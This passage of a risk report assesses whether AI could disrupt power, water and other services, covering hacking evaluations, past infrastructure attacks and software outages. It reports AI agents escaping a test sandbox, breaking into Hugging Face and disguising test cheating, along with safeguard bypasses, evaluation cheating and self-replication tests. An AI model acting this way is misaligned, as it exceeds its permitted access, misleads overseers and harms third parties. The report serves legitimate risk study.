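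AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow about threefold at the first rate and sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. But only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of those, so AISI can no longer measure the best models well this way.

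Zero Energy is a harder range that simulates the network of a fictional research company. AISI built it with modern security measures and without deliberately including a way in for the attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

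Despite its name, Zero Energy contains no industrial equipment. It is still relevant to industrial attacks because the earlier models got stuck on the office computers in Cooling Tower. The newest models would probably complete Cooling Tower more often than three times in ten.

Attacking Zero Energy was easier than attacking a well-run company. Automatic security software ran on the machines, but nobody watched the network or responded to alerts. An error in the network's setup also let the models reach protected machines more directly than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could evade a capable security team, but thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

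The models in this test ran without their usual safeguards, so an ordinary customer might not get the same help. But when AISI tested GPT-5.5, it took AISI six hours to develop a way past the safeguards that worked on every malicious hacking request in that test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards.

### A test on real machinery

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services, has tested AI models on real industrial equipment. Its laboratory network represented a factory and had hundreds of devices, including programmable logic controllers, a motor and a robotic arm. The models met all eight of the firm's attack objectives, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In one run, a model was acting inside the industrial control zone just over 16 minutes after breaching the edge of the network. In another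 test, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that a person had to approve each time the models used a security weakness or took an action with a physical effect. It describes the findings, which Booz Allen published on 6 October, as preliminary. Booz Allen used two models from leading developers but did not name them. The models met each of eight objectives, but the results do not show how often they would succeed if they tried again.

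Firewalls and the separation between parts of the network slowed the models or blocked some of their actions. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting prevented a model from starting the motor remotely. The models often found another way, but each detour takes time, and a non-replicating AI can act only until its operator switches it off.

Moving a robotic arm shows that a model can get from a computer network to a machine, but it is little evidence that a model could keep a city's power off for two weeks.

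### What AI developers report

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes it as the first of the company's models to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. A model could meet either condition without being able to operate a power station.

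Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the same model, found a clear weakness in evasion. The model succeeded in 100% of simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in only 52% of evasion tests, almost the same as its predecessor's 51%. Evasion matters especially for an AI that somebody can switch off, because detection may end the attack. Irregular also found that the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets, whereas AISI later reported that it had taken over a network that AISI called hardened. The two organisations are probably using the word for different levels of protection, so neither result shows how the model would perform against well-defended systems in general.

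Anthropic reports in its system card (the safety document published with a model) that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall hacking abilities of any models it had released by then. The tests it highlights include some based on the Firefox browser and on open-source programs. These measure skill at finding and exploiting flaws in ordinary software, which would help an attacker get into a utility's office network. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model understands pumps or transformers.

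### Why real networks differ from simulated ones

Simulated networks usually have no defenders, which makes attacks look easier than they would be in practice. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, published in April 2026, measured this effect by adding AI agents as defenders. Attacking agents succeeded in 41% to 100% of cases without defenders and in 0% to 55% with them. In a military scenario, the defending agent kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In a scenario based on a company network, it only slowed the attacker and reduced the number of machines lost by 45%. Few utilities have an AI defender on duty, so the success rates without defenders may be more realistic for a small water company.

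Models also make mistakes that may have no consequences in a simulation. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested models on realistic networks in June. They completed a substantial share of the tasks, but their results varied between runs, and they attacked decoys and left signs that could alert defenders. Suppose a model completes an attack in three of ten attempts, as on Cooling Tower. If it can make five independent attempts undetected, it has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first failure alerts defenders who then lock it out, its chance stays at 30%.

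A test may also overstate a model's ability if the model cheats. In a July 2026 study, AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that exploits a flaw in the test can reach the goal without the skill the test was supposed to measure, and the flaw won't exist in a real plant.

Simulated equipment is also simpler than real equipment. Herttuainen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis*, rebuilt the network from a 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid to test attack-planning software, but had to make assumptions about much of the equipment because its configuration was not public. A real attacker would face the same gaps in knowledge and could not fill them with assumptions. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) draws a similar lesson from about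 forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful reached the machinery, and these differed mainly in how well the attackers understood it.

The tests also give the model a target, whereas someone planning a catastrophe would have to choose which sites to attack and, for a very wide blackout, coordinate attacks on many of them.

Other features of the tests make the models look weaker than they are. Frenos used a fairly simple harness, and its co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that a better one could have improved the results. AISI limited each run on its earlier ranges to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The models were still improving when they reached that limit, and a determined state could use far more tokens. AISI also did not measure how much the Zero Energy models could help a human attacker, although people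 have already used AI-written scripts in real attacks.

Real networks can also be easier targets than simulated ones. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that infrastructure operators have to keep old equipment running continuously and have few opportunities to test changes. They are criticising research on defences, but the same conditions leave known weaknesses unrepaired for longer. Old equipment may also react badly to unexpected messages, so a clumsy attack that counts as a failure in a simulation could interrupt a real service, although the interruption would probably be brief and local.

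The tests probably underestimate how many poorly defended office networks the best models could enter, because more money and better tools would help most with that part of an attack. But they probably overestimate how easily a model could use that access to cause a long outage, because that depends on details of the plant that the tests supply or leave out. The evidence for the first premise of the catastrophe argument, that an AI can gain influence over essential services, is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it could keep them out of service.

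### How long leading models will remain non-replicating

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an American AI safety group, reported in May 2026 that several open-weight models had copied themselves to another machine in tests when told to do so.

The test machines were unusually vulnerable. Landymore reports in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that the researchers had deliberately given them security flaws to find. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. O'Reilly also argued that defenders would notice a model sending 100 gigabytes of weights across a network each time it took over a machine.

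The objection about weak machines was stronger in May, before GPT-6 Astra's success on Zero Energy showed that a leading model can take over a network with modern protections and no planted route. O'Reilly's point about monitoring still applies, because no staff were watching that network. The size of the weights is a less reliable defence, since a one-gigabit-per-second connection can move 100 gigabytes in about 13 minutes, and Dubber and Lazar's examples of large data thefts show that companies can miss transfers of this size.

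A copied model also needs hardware to run on. The largest models need several specialised chips with a lot of memory, which a typical water company doesn't own. An AI might therefore be able to break into thousands of office networks but copy itself to only a few of them. Smaller models can run on more machines but are usually worse at breaking in.

When customers can use a leading model only through the developer's servers, whether it can replicate itself already depends more on how well the developer protects the weights and controls what the model does than on the model's hacking skill. Such models could remain non-replicating for years if the protection holds.

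Open-weight models have no such protection. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that they were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, and Haigh expects them to match Astra's abilities during 2027. Some will probably then be able to copy themselves between reasonably well-protected networks that have suitable chips. An attacker could still keep such a model on a single set of machines, but a power grid's defenders could no longer assume it would stay there.

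## Recorded cyberattacks on power, water and other services

Past cyberattacks show what happens between a break-in and the return of service, which tests on simulated networks mostly leave out. As far as is publicly known, people directed all the attacks below, although AI probably wrote some of the code used in the Polish one.

| Attack | What stopped | Duration | How service returned | Known part of AI |
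|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Power to about 225,000 customers | 3 to 6 hours | Crews closed switches by hand | None |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Power in part of Kyiv | About an hour | Staff took manual control | None |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Company computers in many countries | Days to weeks | Victims rebuilt their networks | None |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | A major fuel pipeline on the US East Coast | About 5 days | The company restarted it | None |
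| Poland, December 2025 | Remote control of at least 30 wind and solar farms, and a turbine at a heat plant | Short, for the turbine | Staff reloaded backups | Probably wrote a data-destroying script |
| US water systems, July 2026 | Pumps and controllers in several states | A couple of hours in one town | Staff took manual control | None confirmed |
| British power plant, July 2026 | One small plant | 4 days | Staff repaired it, by means not made public | None confirmed |
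| French supermarkets, October 2026 | Refrigeration in hundreds of shops | About 6 hours | Shops threw away the food | None confirmed |

### Ukraine, NotPetya and Colonial Pipeline

On 23 December 2015, attackers remotely opened switches at more than 50 substations belonging to three Ukrainian power companies. *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from the CyOTE programme at Idaho National Laboratory, says that about 225,000 customers lost power, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gives the same number. A customer is a household or business with a connection. Assuming 2.5 people per customer and six hours without power, the outage comes to about 140,000 person-days, or about 0.02% of GovAI's 700 million.

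Power returned quickly because the switches still worked and people could reach them. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reported that crews went to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring all service within three to six hours while the companies' control software was still infected. SANS warned that utilities relying more heavily on automation might not be able to do this across large parts of their networks.

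According to CyOTE, the attackers had probably started preparing by May 2014, about 19 months before they cut power for a few hours. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's security centre, rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low.

In December 2016, another attack cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) analyses the malware that the attackers reportedly used, which could operate grid equipment without a person giving each command. Joe Slowik, an analyst at the industrial security firm Dragos, later argued that the attackers had also meant to do lasting damage to equipment while staff were restoring power, but failed because they made mistakes.

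NotPetya spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and made the data on infected computers unrecoverable. The usual estimate of the damage is about $10 billion, which is ten times SB 53's threshold and a tenth of GovAI's. Victims such as the shipping company Maersk had to rebuild much of their networks. Most of the cost came from business computers, and the businesses' physical equipment generally survived.

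In May 2021, criminals seeking a ransom locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution for about five days, and many filling stations ran out of fuel as drivers rushed to buy it. An attacker may therefore stop a service without reaching the operational technology if the owner can't tell whether the equipment is safe to run.

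### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a power station that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. A month later, the *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, described the aim as purely destructive.

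At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the devices that let grid companies monitor and control the sites remotely, but the farms kept generating power. CERT Polska concluded that the attackers had enough access to risk disrupting generation, but that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. At the large heat plant, security software blocked the attackers' data-destroying program. Someone had been exploring that plant's network since at least March, though investigators could not confirm that it was the same group.

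The clearest sign of AI was at the manufacturing company, where CERT Polska judged that a language model had probably written most of the script that destroyed the company's files. The script's method of overwriting files seemed designed to save time but was much slower in practice. AI had probably saved the attackers some programming, but they had not checked the script very well.

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* disclosed an attack on a second, smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The attackers stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and no customers lost heat or electricity.

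Staff began restoring equipment at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still active in the plant's network. The attackers did not leave until about 10:10. The plant still recovered quickly, but it was a single site with backups ready to load.

Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant that day, so its managers first assumed that a contractor's engineer had made a mistake. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew about the other attacks, and its analysis took more than three months. An AI that attacked only one plant might run for a long time before anyone thought of switching the AI off.

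Experts also disagreed about who was responsible. CERT Polska linked the equipment behind the attack to a group that some security companies call Berserk Bear. ESET, a Slovak security company, blamed a different group, Sandworm, with medium confidence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiper Attack on Polish Power Grid Linked to Russia’s Sandworm*. Other researchers have tied both groups to Russia, so the disagreement may matter little to a diplomat, but it would matter more to someone trying to find the one operator who could switch off an AI.

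### American water systems and a British power plant

In late July 2026, the pump at the water treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota, stopped working. The town's about 1,700 residents used water from a storage tank, and workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by running the pump manually, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). Other towns soon reported similar problems. Clayton County, near Atlanta, briefly told residents to boil their water after a pumping station failed.

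The known scale of the attacks grew over the following month. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* reports attacks on more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota alone. CBS News's *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) cites sources who said the attacks had reached at least a dozen states. CISA then said it had seen malicious activity against more than 100 internet-connected water and wastewater systems during July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Some of these systems may not have lost service.

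Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, told NPR that he could not recall another attack that affected operations at so many targets at once. But the United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, and the attackers reached well under 1% of them. Many of the others were probably harder to reach. One wastewater operator in Minnesota told NPR that he kept his system off the internet because securing it would cost too much. An AI could attack exposed systems faster than people can, but it could not use the same route to reach a pump that isn't connected to the internet.

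The physical effects included flooding and loss of water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) says the severity depended partly on what the controller did and whether staff could switch to manual operation. Officials reported no evidence that the drinking water had become unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI. US officials suspected Iran, which was at war with the United States, but the government had not formally blamed anyone by mid-August.

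Around the same time, hackers linked to Iran shut down a small British power plant. Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days*, which retells a report in *The Telegraph*, says staff spent four days restoring it. A government source called the plant "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity", and the government said the wider energy system was never at risk, according to LBC's *UK power generator forced to shut down for four days*.

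The British plant was out of service for four days, much longer than the Ukrainian substations, but no customers lost power because other stations replaced its output. To cause a blackout, an attacker would have had to disable many large plants before the grid could bring in replacements. The outage still suggests that repairs after a cyberattack can take days, but it is limited evidence because the authorities have not said what kind of plant it was or what the hackers damaged.

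### AI-written scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that unidentified hackers were using AI to write scripts for attacking programmable logic controllers made by Siemens, a German engineering company. The scripts were disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. The agencies' warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), lists energy, water, chemicals and food among the industries the hackers targeted most.

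The agencies judged that the hackers were probably studying targets and testing their methods to prepare for later disruption. The advisory is evidence that attackers find AI useful for work on industrial equipment. It describes no outage caused by the scripts, so it is not evidence that AI has made their attacks more damaging.

NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA say that AI greatly reduces the expertise and time needed to write such scripts. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks explained in an interview for *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) that attackers once might have had to buy a controller or study its technical manuals before they could attack it successfully.

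A language model can explain a controller because the controller's manuals are public, but a particular plant's drawings and settings usually are not. AI may therefore help attackers more with stopping a controller than with using it to destroy the machinery it runs.

Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, is more worried. He said the activity was the first half of a disruptive operation and the second half would take little effort, Greig reported in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (2026). Stopping one controller may take little effort, but keeping a region without power takes much more.

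### Refrigeration in European supermarkets

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, hackers made refrigeration systems in French supermarkets heat food instead of cooling it. The chains' counts, reported in Tahiti Infos' *Des supermarchés français touchés par une cyberattaque inédite de leurs installations frigorifiques* (2026), add up to about 500 shops. Some equipment caught fire. Danfoss, the Danish manufacturer of the control systems, said most of the affected units were old products that no longer received security updates.

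Temperatures reached 50°C and stayed high for about six hours, according to Antena 3's *Cum au fost atacate sute de frigidere din magazinele din Franța* (2026), which cites Reuters. One shop owner thought the attack had begun at about 11 p.m., but nobody noticed until 4 a.m., when a delivery driver found the storage area flooded by a sprinkler that the heat had set off. By then, switching off whatever had sent the commands would have saved little of the food.

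A later wave hit shops in Belgium, Estonia, Ireland, Luxembourg and Sweden. *Les congélateurs des supermarchés à travers l'Europe ont été touchés* (2026) reports that Sweden's national cybersecurity centre had urged owners of exposed equipment to update it in the preceding weeks. Warnings like this, and like the French attack itself, help little if owners can't or don't act on them in time.

Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* found no confirmed evidence that AI had played any part in the French attack. The article also reports a warning from Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, that AI-powered attacks on power, banking, internet or water systems were plausible within a year. He offered no evidence that anyone was preparing such an attack. The supermarket attack shows that hackers can disable hundreds of sites in one night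 through a single manufacturer's equipment, a deliberate common-mode failure. But each shop's refrigerators work independently, and a grid operator would usually notice a failed substation in much less than five hours.

### Why the effects have usually been temporary

People who expect limited harm usually argue that cyberattacks on infrastructure have had local, temporary and reversible effects. One physical reason is that a hacker mostly gives commands to the victim's own equipment, which often works again once the owner regains control. By contrast, a missile that hits a transformer, like those Russia has fired at Ukraine's grid, destroys it, and the owner has to replace it.

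Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) set out this argument in *The End of the Gray Zone?* to dispute its future relevance. They note that cyberattacks have helped armies most when the attacker was much stronger than the victim. Russia's attacks on Ukrainian communications and energy at the start of the 2022 invasion were limited in scale, and Ukraine recovered quickly.

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer explains the pattern with a "subversive trilemma", in which attackers who gain speed, intensity or control tend to lose some of the other two. The 2015 attack in Ukraine was well controlled but took about 19 months to prepare. NotPetya did far more damage but spread well beyond Ukraine. A small change to the target's software may also lock hackers out before they are ready to attack.

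Some effects of cyberattacks can't be reversed. Erased data may be lost permanently. In 2022, hackers caused molten steel to spill at a mill in Iran, starting a fire, though the damage was local. Bahrami and colleagues add that keeping a grid down for weeks would impose costs comparable to those of physical damage, even if the equipment stayed intact. But nobody has kept a grid down that long through a cyberattack alone.

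### Did attackers hold back, or lack staff?

One reply is that the attackers could have done more but chose not to. In October 2021, hackers disabled about 80% of Iran's more than 4,300 filling stations, and in December 2023 they disabled about 70%. Bahrami and colleagues attribute both attacks to Israel. In the first attack, the hackers spared some stations and warned the emergency services. After the second, they said they could have disabled every station.

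The boast is weak evidence of restraint, since making it carried no risk. The warning to the emergency services is better evidence, because it could have alerted the authorities before the attack was over. Russia is much less likely to have held back in 2022. It was trying to conquer Ukraine and was willing to bomb power stations, so it had little reason to limit its cyberattacks on the grid. More likely, its hackers were unable to do more damage, or its commanders found missiles more reliable.

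Bahrami and colleagues put more weight on a shortage of skilled people. Even a large state has only enough analysts to study targets and programmers to write tools for a few demanding operations at once. AI could do this work for many targets simultaneously. It could also continually check its access to each target and look for a new way in when access is lost.

The speed of an attack can be compared with the speed of recovery. Suppose an AI disables 20 substations a day while crews restore 10. After ten days, 100 substations are out of service, even though crews could quickly repair any one of them on its own. The outage would keep growing for as long as the AI disabled substations faster than crews restored them, even if it destroyed nothing.

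Once the operator switched off a non-replicating AI, the crews in the example could clear the backlog in another ten days. While the AI was still running, they could slow it by leaving restored substations under manual control, as the Ukrainian crews did. The argument is therefore strongest when nobody can or will switch the AI off quickly.

There is less evidence that AI already supplies the missing staff. Bahrami and colleagues cite a nine-month campaign in which a Chinese group used Anthropic's model Claude against Vietnamese telephone companies and government databases. Claude helped at almost every stage, but Anthropic judged that the purpose was to collect intelligence. Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that there is no publicly known, complete example of an AI-enabled campaign on the scale they fear.

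The strongest case cited for cyberattacks as a strategic weapon is Israel's record against Iran, though it partly weakens the argument about staff. Hackers disabled most of Iran's filling stations in 2021, before AI agents could do such work. People could evidently cause nationwide disruption without AI if they had enough time and a target that depended on one system.

AI could also help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers use them. Bahrami and colleagues accept this but expect attackers to benefit more for now. An attacker needs only one way in, and can use AI without the rules and purchasing procedures that slow down a utility. They are probably right about old industrial equipment, because a flaw that AI finds in seconds may remain until the owner replaces the device. But the defence that worked in Ukraine, operating switches by hand, does not depend on repairing flaws before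 attackers find them.

### How few attackers have aimed for maximum damage

Past cases offer limited reassurance because few capable attackers seem to have tried to cause a catastrophe. The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline wanted money, and *The Telegraph* suggested that the attack on the British plant may have been a demonstration. Marcin Dudek, the head of CERT Polska, said after the December attacks that he knew of no other destructive cyberattack on the energy sector in a NATO or EU country, according to SecurityWeek.

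The attacks on Ukraine in 2015, 2016 and 2022 and on Poland in 2025 come closest to serious attempts at large-scale damage. None caused a catastrophe, but four failures are too few to rule out a substantial chance of success. A method that worked half the time would still fail four times in a row in about 6% of cases. This calculation also assumes that the four were independent attempts at the same thing, but the attack on Poland targeted wind and solar farms whose combined loss would not have destabilised the grid.

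The public record is also incomplete. Companies may hide attacks, and some may mistake them for accidents, as the managers of the smaller Polish plant did at first. This mostly affects the count of small incidents, since investigators would look hard for the cause of a week-long blackout. No cyberattack is known to have kept a large population without power for days, so probably none has.

That absence is good evidence that such an attack was difficult for the people who had the skill and a reason to try it, most of whom worked for states. It is much weaker evidence about the few people who want destruction for its own sake and whom AI would help most, because past attacks include almost no examples of what they would do.

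## Outages caused by faulty software and by AI agents acting without instruction

Some of the widest computer outages on record happened without an attacker, when a company made a mistake in software that its customers relied on and services stopped in many countries at once. These outages are the closest precedents for an AI that disables services by accident, because the fault began with a company that already had access. There is also one well-documented case, from July 2026, of AI agents breaking into another company's systems without anyone telling them to.

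### CrowdStrike and Amazon

CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes a program called Falcon that watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new attack methods. In 2024 it sent these files to all customers at once, including those who had chosen to delay new versions of Falcon itself.

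On 19 July 2024, one of these files required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the last one, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Earlier files had never used the 21st item, so nobody had noticed the mismatch. CrowdStrike's automatic checks had passed the file because they also contained a mistake. Many computers restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again.

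CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1% of those running Windows. A computer that kept crashing often couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair many machines one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The crashes destroyed no equipment, but about ten days passed before CrowdStrike reported that roughly 99% of the computers were back online. Power grids kept running, partly because programmable logic controllers generally don't use Windows.

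Amazon's failure began in software that was supposed to keep a service available. Amazon rents computing power to other companies, and many of its own systems and its customers' programs depend on a database called DynamoDB. To reach the database, a program looks up its name in a directory, which returns a numerical address. Amazon had automated the upkeep of that directory entry. One program drew up plans listing the addresses to use, and several identical programs, called enactors, put the plans into effect. Having several enactors meant that the loss of one would not matter. On the night of 19 October 2025, two of them interfered with each other in Amazon's northern Virginia data centres:

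1. One enactor ran unusually slowly while putting an old plan into effect.
2. Another put a newer plan into effect and began deleting outdated ones.
3. The slow enactor finished, which replaced the newer plan with the old one.
4. The other enactor deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and left the directory entry empty.

Programs then received no address when they looked up DynamoDB. The automation could not fix the empty entry, so engineers repaired it by hand, and the database returned after less than three hours. But the system that manages Amazon's rented servers had lost track of many of them. It tried to register them all again at once and fell so far behind that requests expired before it could finish them. Engineers had to restrict new work while it caught up, and the whole outage lasted almost 15 hours.

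Both faults affected many customers without copying themselves from machine to machine, because CrowdStrike could already send files to every customer's computer and Amazon's customers had already moved their programs into its data centres. An AI that prepared CrowdStrike's files or managed Amazon's directory could affect as many customers without breaking in anywhere. If it did so by mistake, the repairs would probably resemble those after these outages, but an AI that meant to do harm could also try to erase data, which would make recovery much slower.

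### The outages of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Outlook email, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services failed for almost 24 hours. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the failure to a defect in the company's gateway servers, which connect users to services such as email. The defect appeared only under heavy load. That day some servers were offline for maintenance, Teams traffic had moved to the gateways that handled email, and North American demand was at its peak.

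When a server stops responding, Microsoft's software automatically moves users to healthy servers. This made an Outlook outage worse, according to Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026). The extra traffic overloaded other servers with the same defect, until more than 80% of the affected gateways had stopped responding. The outage was therefore both a cascading failure and a common-mode one. A separate mechanism that should have contained the problem also failed, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

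One lesson from the CrowdStrike outage was to release updates gradually, so that a fault shows up in a few places first. Microsoft had done this with its defective change, which it introduced in July and spread across its network over several weeks, but nothing went wrong for more than three months. Its load tests missed the defect because they used older hardware and different traffic. A flaw in an AI model that appears only in rare conditions could get past the same precautions.

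After finding the defect, engineers still had to take each server out of service, restart it, correct it, restart it again and reconnect it, which prolonged the outage, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that some British hospitals cancelled operations and went back to paper records, and cites an estimate of $7 billion in losses. If all of the roughly 430 million users had lost service for a day, the cost would be about $16 per person-day, compared with about $143 in GovAI's blackout. The real cost per person-day is probably higher because some users kept their service, but losing email is still much less harmful than losing electricity.

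The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped takeoffs nationwide for almost five hours. Excessive network traffic had overwhelmed old equipment and disrupted 17 of the 22 regional control centres, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. The FAA identified two possible sources, one of them a site in Arkansas where a contractor had been installing a new router. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) cites sources who blamed a network update.

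Some radar and radio links kept working throughout the outage, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. The FAA kept other planes on the ground as a precaution, much as Colonial Pipeline had shut down its pipeline. The FAA had recently begun introducing an AI-enhanced tool called SMART, but the tool's maker denied any connection with the outage, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026).

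JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had trouble that month, so some officials suspected a common cause. AI tools had been finding software flaws much faster than people could, and companies were hurrying to install patches to fix them. Senator Mark Warner thought this rush was the likely explanation, according to Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*. Yuval Itzchakov of the company A Security says in The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

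The public evidence supports this explanation in only one case. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said an internal communications system failed while the NSA was patching a flaw that researchers had found with heavy AI assistance. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) calls this the only recent outage that anyone had explicitly and publicly tied to AI. Microsoft's defect was four months old, and the company said its outage was "not related to cyber or AI". *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FAA's problems arose during an upgrade of old equipment, and that officials found no evidence of malice or of a link between the outages.

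Hurried patching is still a plausible way for AI to cause outages without controlling anything. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* that former security officials warn it raises the risk of downtime. Attackers are known to have used only 1,363 of the roughly 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, according to The Business Times. Most patches could therefore wait for proper testing, but companies don't know in advance which ones.

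### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each task requires an agent to find a flaw in a practice program and use it to obtain hidden text. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company gave the agents weaker safeguards than its public products have, to learn what the agents could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without open access to the internet.

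OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks left messages for one another on an internal file server and found a way to reach the internet. They took over a program belonging to a customer of another cloud company, then used login details that people had left exposed online to get into Hugging Face. By 12 July they had extensive control of several groups of its servers. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, and one paused for this reason. Another posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline.

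OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Most ran on an unreleased research model. Within four hours the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They then spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

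Hugging Face had concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, in a report quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). METR and Redwood's explanation has better support, because they could read the agents' reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with the company excluded its safeguards and the extent of the break-in from their review. The evidence on damage therefore comes mainly from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

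The reported damage was small. According to the report that Schneier quotes, the agents read five customer datasets that seemed connected to hacking tests, along with some operational records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no tampering with public models or datasets, though it had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. The clearest interruption of a service came earlier, on 4 July, when the agents used OpenAI's internal file server so heavily that it stopped working. Nothing suggests that they meant to disable it. An agent with access to a utility's network could overload a system in the same way while working on an unrelated task.

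As far as anyone has reported, the models stayed on OpenAI's servers, so the company could have stopped them at any time, but it had difficulty realising that it needed to. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Schneier compares the incident to the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet in 1988, but the worm spread by copying itself.

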